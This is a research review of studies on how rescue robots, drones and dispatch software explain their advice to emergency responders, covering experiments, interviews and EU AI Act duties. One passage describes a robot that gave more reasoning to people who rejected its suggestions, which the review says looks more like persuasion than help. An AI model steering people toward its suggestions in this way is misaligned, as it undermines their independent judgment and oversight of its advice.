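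| Team performance | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Questions answered correctly, separate work | 18% | 42% | 47% | 44% |
| Questions answered correctly, shared work | 56% | 59% | 71% | 69% |
| Workload (0 to 100), separate work | 39 | 35 | 30 | 34 |
| Workload (0 to 100), shared work | 45 | 39 | 37 | 37 |

People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one (p < .0001), but giving reasons did not detectably increase trust further. The extra messages did not detectably raise workload. Communication style had no significant effect on team performance, although teams with the silent robot ranked lowest.

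The paper concludes that explanations increased reliance. People relied more on the explaining robot than on the silent one (p < .05), but the difference between the explaining and transparent robots was not significant. People relied most on the adaptive robot, which gave fewer reasons. Only the difference between the adaptive and silent robots would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons.

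It is also unclear whether more reliance was good. RescueBot moved more slowly than the person, so leaving a victim to it could waste time, though it could also free the person to search elsewhere. The robot never misidentified a victim or tried to carry someone it couldn't, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would catch such errors.

The strongest evidence for having a robot give reasons comes from situation awareness, but it doesn't show that reasons helped people keep track of what the robot was doing. When people shared the work with RescueBot, only those whose robot explained itself knew significantly more than those whose robot was silent (p < .05). But two of the eight questions asked which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify, and its explanations stated both limits. Those two questions were worth 25 percentage points, more than the explaining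 robot's entire 15-point lead over the silent one. Knowing a robot's limits is still useful, because it tells a person which victims will need her help.

Sharing the work had clearer effects than the messages did. It lowered trust and team performance and raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4. People also relied on the robot less, and the researchers suggest that lower trust was the cause. A simpler explanation is that the robot could no longer carry critically injured adults, so the person had to bring them in.

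In the shared task, each extra percentage point of situation awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance, and each extra message the person sent was associated with 0.70 more points. Trust did not predict performance. These are correlations, but they give little reason to design a robot's messages mainly to raise trust.

Verhagen's 2026 doctoral thesis includes this experiment and another in which 80 people worked with a simulated robot that let them down partway through. Trust returned to its starting level except in teams that carried out some actions jointly. In those teams, trust also seemed to follow the robot's actual trustworthiness more closely. People may therefore learn things about a robot by working jointly with it that they don't learn from its messages.

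### When falling behind brings more to read

A robot could avoid explaining too much or too little by adjusting its explanations to its partner. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) tested this with 60 people in another online rescue task. Participants had eight minutes to find victims, some behind fallen trees or boulders, and earned six points for each critically injured victim and three for each mildly injured one.

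Whenever RescueBot found a victim or an obstacle, it made a suggestion and could explain it by giving its confidence, the features that mattered most, and what would have changed the suggestion. Four versions of RescueBot used different rules for how much of this explanation to add.

| Version | When it gave more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Comparison | At random |
| Adjusted to trust | When the person had been rejecting its suggestions |
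| Adjusted to performance | When the team's predicted score fell |
| Adjusted to workload | When the person's estimated workload fell |

People whose explanations depended on performance were more satisfied with them than the comparison group (4.23 against 3.74, p = .006). But they scored lower (19.2 points against 25.0, p = .025), a difference equivalent to losing nearly one critically injured victim. The researchers think the time spent reading lowered their scores. Teams that fell behind got more text, on the assumption that the person needed more information, but reading it took time and could put them further behind.

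Adjusting RescueBot's explanations to a person's trust or workload raised trust (p = .041 and p = .028, respectively) but didn't significantly change the score. The trust-based version gave more reasoning to people who rejected suggestions, which looks more like a way to persuade people than to help them judge the suggestions. RescueBot based its suggestions on what nine people said they would do, so rejecting one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

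About 15 people used each version, and the researchers compared three versions with the random one on five measures. None of the four significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 comparisons. Everyone received some reasoning, so the experiment tested rules for adjusting explanations, not whether to explain at all. Even so, the drop in score is a good reason to test how any such rule affects both the team's results and its satisfaction.

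### A robot that chooses who decides

Some decisions in a fire require weighing one person's life against another's. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) studied a simulated firefighting robot that kept the less morally sensitive decisions and passed the others to its human partner. The partner could always take a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

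The scenarios drew on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with a real firefighting robot. The brigade's experts chose the features that mattered in each kind of decision, such as temperature and the time left before the building might collapse. Then 54 survey participants rated how morally sensitive different versions of each situation were. The researchers turned the ratings into formulas that predict moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6.

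Take the decision to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. Its formula is:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety limit) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the fire)

Suppose that 40 minutes remain, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the fire.

1. The robot finds the victim and calculates a sensitivity of 6.47 − 0.050 × 40, or 4.47.
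2. It compares this with a threshold. The less autonomous robot hands over any decision above 3.5, so the person decides. The more autonomous robot hands over only those above 5.0, so it keeps this one.
3. A message describes the situation and the options, names who will decide and gives the predicted sensitivity.
4. The person accepts this arrangement or changes it.

At the same heat and distance, the less autonomous robot would start handing over this decision with about 59 minutes left, and the more autonomous one with about 29. The researchers set the thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which survey participants became uncomfortable with a robot deciding.

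A third of the participants saw only the message in step 3. Another third also saw feature contributions, which start from the sensitivity of an average case. The simplest way to calculate a contribution for a formula like this is to multiply the feature's weight by the difference between its current value and its average. If we assume an average of 75 minutes, with half of all cases below the temperature limit and half close to the fire, the display would contain these numbers.

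| Part of the prediction | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Average case | 1.5 |
| Only 40 minutes until collapse | +1.8 |
| Temperature above the limit | +1.0 |
| Victim far from the fire | +0.2 |
| Total | 4.5 |

The last third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options instead. In this case, sending firefighters in might save the victim but injure the crew, while keeping them out would protect the crew but the victim might die. (This wording is invented.) The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment, whereas a robot in a real fire would have to predict them.

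The feature contributions display shows why the robot rated the decision as sensitive, while the consequences display describes what could follow from each choice. The consequences display is closer to how the fire commanders interviewed by Klein and colleagues tested an action.

### People took back more decisions when they saw consequences

The 72 participants came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and 51 of them were aged 25 to 34. Each did two 15-minute missions in person, one with each robot, and saw the same type of explanation in both. They searched 14 offices for victims while the robot moved around, put out fires and reported what it was doing.

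| Measure | Effect of the explanation | With the more autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability | None detected (p = .25) | No detectable change (p = .34) |
| Trust in the robot's morals | None detected (p = .26) | Lower (p < .005) |
| Stated agreement with who decided | None detected | Lower (p < .01) |
| Share of the robot's assignments left unchanged | Lower with consequences (p < .05) | Lower (p < .0001) |
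| Meaningful human control | None detected (p = .17) | Lower (p < .05) |

The explanation affected what people did but not what they said about the robot. The researchers ranked all 144 missions by the share of assignments that people left unchanged. The average rank was 59 with consequences, 78 with feature contributions, which many AI systems offer as explanations, and 80 with no extra information. The rank with consequences differed significantly from the other two (F = 6.07 and 5.88, both p < .05).

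A second analysis counted individual decisions and found the same link between explanation and behaviour (χ² = 27.90, p < .0001). People who saw consequences took decisions back more often than expected if the explanation made no difference, and people without extra information did so less often. The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test treats each decision as if it came from a different person. The published statistics imply nearly 1,900 decisions, about 26 per person. The link was also weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking is better evidence because it uses one score per person per mission.

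With the more autonomous robot, people who saw consequences took back more decisions once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups did not. Above that level, survey participants disliked leaving the decision to a robot. The pattern suggests that seeing consequences helped people pick out the decisions that mattered most to them, instead of making them warier in general. But it comes from a graph in which each point represents about 25 decisions, and the researchers report no test of whether chance could have produced it.

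Even in that range, people across all three groups stepped in only 27% of the time on average. Verhagen and colleagues think these people struggled to act on their responsibility. Some may have been content to let the robot decide, since those who left its decisions alone mostly described it as capable, predictable and ethical.

The paper concludes that showing people consequences leads them to take on more moral responsibility. Interviews with 22 participants offer only limited support for this. People who saw consequences gave human control or responsibility as a reason for taking a decision back in five comments, but people who saw feature contributions did so in four. The group without extra information made no such comments. Both explanations may have prompted such thoughts, with only consequences changing behaviour enough to measure.

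Taking back more decisions from the robot did not lead to more rescues. Most participants saved every victim, so explanations could hardly improve the result. Reckless orders also could not kill firefighters, who turned back automatically when sent into too much danger. There was no agreed standard for who should have made each decision. The experiment therefore shows that explaining consequences made people more willing to overrule the robot, but not whether it helped them judge when to do so.

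Each person's score for meaningful human control was the lowest of five component scores: how much in control they felt, what they knew about the situation, how well they understood the robot, how sensibly they stepped in, and how responsible they felt. An explanation that improved one component would not raise the overall score if another was still the lowest, which makes the lack of an overall effect less surprising.

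Verhagen and colleagues also conclude that people prefer more involvement to a more autonomous robot. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the two robots, although one gave them 71% of the decisions and the other 19%. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot and 11 the more autonomous one, a split that could be due to chance. The lower agreement with the more autonomous robot is stronger evidence for their conclusion. Nearly half the participants failed to notice how much a robot was deciding for them, even though it announced each assignment, which also matters for safety.

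### The TEAMS mapping robot

Rotterdam's firefighters steer their robot by remote control, which is hard when smoke blocks the camera. They told Verhagen that they most wanted a robot that could find its own way. They also wanted to keep active control and see visual explanations of the robot's suggestions. The thesis describes TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a system based on these wishes.

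1. The operator watches the camera and marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map that the robot builds as it moves.
2. The software scores every spot within range from 0 to 1. It uses 22 rules based on what firefighters said, such as giving a very high score to a spot that is quick to reach and close to both a door and a victim.
3. The screen shows the three best destinations and the three worst, with a chart of the travel time, clutter and distances behind each score.
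4. The operator picks one of the three best, and the robot drives there. She can hide parts of the explanation if the screen is too full.

Four people without firefighting experience tried both TEAMS and ordinary remote control with a small wheeled robot. Cardboard boxes served as walls, and waste bins with sad faces served as victims. The researchers blurred the camera image to imitate smoke.

| Median result | Remote control | TEAMS |
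|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

All four operators found TEAMS easier to control, but they typically located fewer than half as many victims with it. Four people are too few to establish either difference. But in a burning building, operators' liking for a system would not make up for leaving most rooms unsearched. Some of the delay came from slow software and from having to move in short steps.

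Another 26 people watched videos of both systems and reached the opposite conclusion. They rated the operator's workload higher with TEAMS than with remote control (50 against 39 out of 100) and its usability lower (47 against 65; both p < .001). Trust did not differ significantly between the two. Viewers can see a crowded screen but can't feel how hard a joystick is to use. The thesis concludes that such videos are a poor substitute for working with the robot.

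The only professional feedback came from an interview with one fire expert, who had operated firefighting robots and watched the same videos. He valued the automatic driving and thought TEAMS would reduce workload, but he also wanted the option of full manual control and warned against making the system too complicated. He said that in some incidents a crew might map the whole building before dealing with victims, which would need different rules.

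None of these tests shows the effect of the explanations alone, because TEAMS also changed who drove the robot. The most direct evidence comes from two of the four users, who said they hardly looked at the chart of reasons. They could already see the suggested destinations on the map, which may have been enough to choose one. The researchers have not yet put TEAMS on a fire brigade robot, but they recommend doing so at the brigade's training site, where they could also test showing the three destinations with and without the chart.

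### Drone search teams

Drones add to the problem because one operator may have to follow several at once. Some of the research on them measures opinions more than decisions. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports a field trial, but it focuses on what firefighters thought of the drones. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), seven people, all used to fast keyboard games, sorted casualties by drone with AI help and gave that help high trust ratings. They rated their trust only in the version with AI help, so the ratings can't show what any part of its display contributed.

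In their master's thesis, *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue*, Andersen and Michaelsen (2023) studied explanations for what a group of drones had detected. People answered alerts faster under high mental load, and not necessarily less accurately. The load made them faster, so this finding doesn't show that more detailed explanations save time. They also raise the concern that operators who trust the AI too much may lose some of their own skill.

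Wang and Lau, in *Level of detail in visualization for human autonomy teaming*, varied the amount of information more directly. People used a display to direct human searchers and drones. It showed a lost-person model, which estimates where a missing person is likely to be, at four levels of detail. People made more accurate but slower decisions with the most detailed version.

In the vehicle task from Western Australia, by contrast, the fuller screen made students faster, probably because it did some of their arithmetic. A detailed probability map may instead give the operator more to interpret. The delay could still be worthwhile in a wilderness search, where an extra minute spent choosing the right valley could save half an hour of flying a drone over the wrong one.

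## Do the explanations that responders and regulators ask for match what has been tested?

The explanations that responders and regulators ask for only partly match what has been tested. Most experiments vary the reasons or the confidence that a decision aid shows. In interviews, responders talk more about wrong advice, extra work and losing the final say. EU law will mostly require information for the service that runs the system, and few experiments have tested whether this information helps anyone decide.

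### What responders say they need

In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services about how they used technology on calls and what they hoped for and feared from AI.

| Concern | Clinicians who raised it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Wrong or made-up output | 19 |
| More mental load and divided attention | 15 |
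| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Legal liability | 9 |
| Over-reliance and fading skills | 9 |
| Too slow to use, especially if answers need checking | 4 |
| Surveillance, or criticism afterwards of rushed decisions | 2 |

The researchers list no separate category for advice given without reasons. Some of the 19 who worried about errors may have wanted reasons so they could catch them. One paramedic praised a medical search tool for linking its answers to published articles. Such links let users check the answers, though few people could read a journal article while treating a patient.

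*Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department* (Richio, 2024) reports interviews with 12 members of the department, who averaged nearly 14 years' service. Over 80% wanted information that would not distract or overwhelm them, and over 60% wanted to start with less critical uses. They wanted the incident commander to keep the final decision. They mostly hoped for information about the fire itself, such as the state of the building, the hazards inside and the location of each crew member. One asked for "complete transparency" about why the department was adopting a system, not about how the system reached each output.

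Richio belongs to the department, so some colleagues may have been guarded. The percentages are also rough. One of them, 82%, can't come from 12 people, since 10 out of 12 is 83%.

*Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a project that includes the Vienna Fire Department, reaches a similar view from earlier research and accident investigations, without measuring what firefighters want. It starts from the recognition-primed decision model and warns that large amounts of raw data can add to a commander's mental load without improving the decision. One of its cases is a 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The crews attacked it like an ordinary building fire, without realising how quickly the stored ammonium nitrate could explode, and several firefighters died. A warning about that hazard might have helped them,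 but it would have been a fact about the incident, not an explanation of how software reached its advice.

Emergency managers come closer to asking for reasons. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) draws on workshops with American emergency managers, most of whom were cautious about AI and mentioned transparency, bias and the "black box". But someone who complains about a black box may want to know what data went into it, how often it is wrong, or why it gave a particular answer, and each of these requires different information.

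Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* that hospital clinicians considered explanations critical to trusting a tool at first, but less important as they got to know it. Clinicians also didn't mind if two methods explained the same alert differently, as long as the explanations fitted their own reasoning. That condition is worrying because an explanation that always fits a clinician's reasoning can't show her that her reasoning is wrong.

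### Callers who trusted an AI call-taker

Some emergency call centres are considering AI that would answer calls. The caller would then be the one following its advice, usually with no training and no way to judge it. In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 university students and staff who had no formal first-aid training. Each found a mannequin bleeding from a deep shoulder wound and spoke to an early-2024 version of ChatGPT that played the call-taker.

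Only five participants controlled the bleeding properly. The AI left out important steps for some people, and told only 72% of participants to keep pressure on the wound. Yet those who failed rated their trust in it at 18.6 on a scale from 5 to 25, and those who succeeded rated it at 18.0. With only five successes, a real difference could easily have gone undetected, but there is no sign in the ratings that people noticed when the AI's help hadn't worked.

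In the study by Grace and colleagues, participants mostly answered the AI's questions and rarely asked their own. One said the advice was good but wanted more guidance instead of just being told what to do. The researchers did not compare instructions with and without reasons, so their results don't show whether reasons would have helped her or only slowed her down in treating the bleeding wound.

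### How the requests compare with the experiments

| What responders ask for | How far experiments have tested it |
|---|---|
| Reasons for an output | Often, with police officers, doctors and students |
| Confidence in an output | Several times, mostly in laboratories |
| Track record | Rarely, and mainly with members of the public |
| Fit with the workflow | Partly, through time limits and reading times, but seldom during real work |
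| Power to overrule | Hardly at all, because participants nearly always had it |

The last row matters because responders can be formally allowed to overrule a system but find it hard to do so in practice. A service could let dispatchers ignore an alert with one click, or make them type a justification each time. The second rule would probably make dispatchers rely on the alerts more, even if the screen showed the same information. An experiment that varied both the rule and the explanation could show which has the larger effect.

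Interviews are also a limited guide to design. Only six of the 25 ambulance clinicians used AI for their ambulance work, mainly for paperwork and learning, so most were imagining a tool they had never used on a call. And doctors' ratings of explanations have not predicted how they use the advice.

The information people want may also depend on when they would see it. Few doctors in the trauma-room research wanted the display to show how well the system performed, whereas most of the ambulance clinicians worried about errors. These answers are compatible if responders want a tool's accuracy established before an emergency but don't want to read about it during one.

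### Does opacity itself harm decisions?

Visave's article *Transparency in AI for emergency management* (2025) argues that opaque AI creates a "trust deficit" among responders and can lead to poor use of resources during rescues. According to its abstract, 68% of emergency-management AI systems lack adequate documentation of their data sources, and 42% fail to give clear justifications for their recommendations.

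The abstract attributes both figures to "a comprehensive survey" but doesn't name the survey, say who conducted it, give the number of systems or define "adequate" or "clear". Without those details, the figures are not a sound estimate of what is on the market. By contrast, RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) explains how its researchers surveyed AI products. They collected product data between October 2025 and March 2026, using a framework of 45 emergency-management tasks that experts had reviewed.

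Even if both of Visave's figures are right, they are counts of systems and don't measure decisions. According to the abstract, the paper examines how transparency influences responders' decisions in crises, but the abstract describes no participants, no comparison between transparency levels and no measured decision. To show harm, researchers would have to give responders the same advice with and without a justification and record what they did. The *AI and Emergency Management Literature Review* nevertheless cites Visave for the view that black boxes undermine decision-making, and repeated citation can lead readers to mistake an argument for a finding.

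Hou and colleagues describe a more specific way opacity could do harm. A clinician who can't see the AI's assumptions can't notice when one doesn't fit her patient, so she doesn't know when to distrust the advice. The Australian vehicle experiment supports part of this, since students were better at judging the advice when they could see the software's working, although they still missed many of its mistakes.

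But wrong advice can do far more damage than a missing explanation. The biased models that Jabbour and colleagues tested made clinicians much less accurate, with or without heatmaps to explain the models' predictions. One model overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in older patients, and a hospital that had seen its error rates for each age group could have rejected it before any clinician used it. Much of the harm from opacity may therefore arise before the emergency, when a service chooses a system without knowing its faults.

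### What EU law will require of dispatch software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats much emergency software as high-risk. Point 5(d) of its Annex III covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical services, prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen alert and the Swedish ranking of waiting patients both seem to fit.

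Some systems on the list can be exempt from the duties if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. By analogy, a tool that only transcribed emergency calls might also be exempt.

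For systems that do count as high-risk, these duties matter most to responders.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | When it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, information for deployers (the organisations that use the system) | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks, and how to interpret its output | Buying and training |
| Article 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance, interpret the output and override it | Training and the emergency itself |
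| Articles 12 and 26, records | Automatic logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months | Review afterwards |

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, but it does not clearly require reasons on the dispatcher's screen. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". An alert without reasons might therefore comply if the ambulance service received good instructions and trained its staff to interpret the alert. Such training could have taught the Copenhagen dispatchers that about five in six alerts were false, without giving them anything extra to read during a call.

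The instructions must state how accurate the system is, but people who use its advice may be more or less accurate than the system itself. Swedish dispatchers who saw the model's advice picked the sickest patient less often than the model did, so someone who read only the model's accuracy would overestimate the benefit.

Under Article 14, people overseeing a system should stay aware of over-reliance, which the article calls automation bias. It doesn't mention under-reliance, even though the Swedish dispatchers seem to have lost accuracy mainly by overriding advice that deserved more weight. The duty to help people understand a system's capacities as well as its limits could cover both mistakes. But if staff already reject too much good advice, training them only to be suspicious could make their decisions worse.

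These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The starting date for systems listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Older systems may have longer to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public ambulance service that installs an alert in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore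 run it for more than two and a half years after the rules take effect without having to meet them.

The 2026 regulation also relaxed a general duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to support that knowledge. Those that use high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing the systems are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

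The United States has less to compare. Disaster Recovery Journal's *Why Emergency Management's AI Adoption Needs Equity Auditing Requirements* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has begun developing guidance on adopting AI, covering accuracy, data governance, workforce readiness and whether systems can work together. These topics are more about buying and introducing a system than about what a responder should see during an emergency.

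### Information for the emergency and for later

The same alert calls for different information at different times. For a cardiac-arrest alert like Copenhagen's, it might look like this.

| When | Who uses it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| During the call | The dispatcher | A cue to ask about, or a warning that the caller's speech was hard to transcribe |
| In training | Dispatchers | Examples of true and false alerts, and of arrests the software missed |
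| Before buying | Managers | The share of arrests caught, the share of alerts that were right, and results for different groups of callers |
| After an incident | Investigators | What the screen showed and when, which version of the software was running, and what the dispatcher did |

Some faults show up only across many cases, which is a strong argument for requiring the last three kinds. Suppose an alert catches 85% of arrests when callers speak the local language fluently but only 60% when they don't, and that one caller in ten is not fluent. (These figures are invented.) A Copenhagen dispatcher who took 10 to 20 cardiac-arrest calls a year would get only one or two from such callers, far too few to notice the gap. All 65 dispatchers together would get 65 to 130. The service could find the problem by comparing its records for the two groups, even if no explanation had changed a dispatcher's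 decision. It could then tell staff to give less weight to the absence of an alert in such calls, or ask the supplier to fix the software.

According to *Cultivating Trust in AI for Disaster Management* (Kuglitsch, Pelivan and colleagues, 2024), an explanation of one output can show why a system reported a particular earthquake, but finding out why the system repeatedly fails requires information about how it behaves in general.

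Kuglitsch and colleagues give the example of Google's earthquake alert for Android phones, which detects shaking through the phones' motion sensors. During the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, the alerts reportedly reached people only patchily, although many in the region had Android phones. The researchers criticize Google for disclosing too little for outsiders to tell whether the fault lay in training the model, detecting the earthquake or triggering the alert. Without that information, other services can't learn from the failure. The researchers recommend that developers document their training data, publish a short summary of each model's methods and limits, and submit to regular independent audits.

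Records can also help settle who was responsible, which is a reason to keep them whether or not they improve the next decision. One ambulance clinician pointed out that if an AI recommends the wrong protocol, the clinician is still liable for using it. A log could show that the clinician followed reasonable advice or had good grounds for rejecting it. It could also give patients and families a fuller account of what happened.

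But investigators can also use a log unfairly. One might spend an hour studying an explanation that a dispatcher saw for three seconds, then conclude that she should have spotted the mistake. The log therefore needs to show how long the information was visible and what else she was doing. Staff who expect blame for overriding an AI may also start following it to protect themselves, and some of the trauma clinicians feared being sued for overriding one. Rules about reviewing logs afterwards could therefore increase over-reliance on AI during an emergency.

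### Can a duty to disclose add clutter?

A supplier worried about liability may put every warning, reason and percentage on the screen to avoid being accused of hiding anything. Responders would then have to find the useful part while a patient waits. The ambulance clinicians and Philadelphia firefighters both worried about this kind of overload. In the virtual-reality experiment by Koenczoel and colleagues, extra information about the crew did increase commanders' mental load during a mayday call.

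This is a good objection to requiring everything on the screen, but a much weaker objection to requiring any disclosure. A service can study error rates before it buys a system, teach staff about typical mistakes in training, and show only a short cue on the screen. It could also save each call's data and the software version, and generate a fuller explanation if an investigator needs one. That explanation would take none of the dispatcher's time, though it might not accurately describe what the model did.

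Shorter explanations are another option. Talbert, Talbert and colleagues (2026) are working on software that translates the output of LIME, a common method of calculating feature contributions, into brief text suited to paramedics. Someone still has to decide what to leave out, and if the short version omits the one assumption that a paramedic could have checked, it won't help them catch the mistake.

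Disclosure also requires work beyond what responders see on screen. According to StateScoop's *Emergency management's AI challenge isn't technology — it's implementation, new reports say*, reports from the Markle Foundation, a US nonprofit, identify governance, procurement and skills shortages as the main hurdles for emergency-management agencies. A small volunteer ambulance service may have nobody who can interpret a hundred pages of technical documentation. A one-page summary would be more useful if it gave both the share of real cases the software detects and the share of its alerts that are correct.
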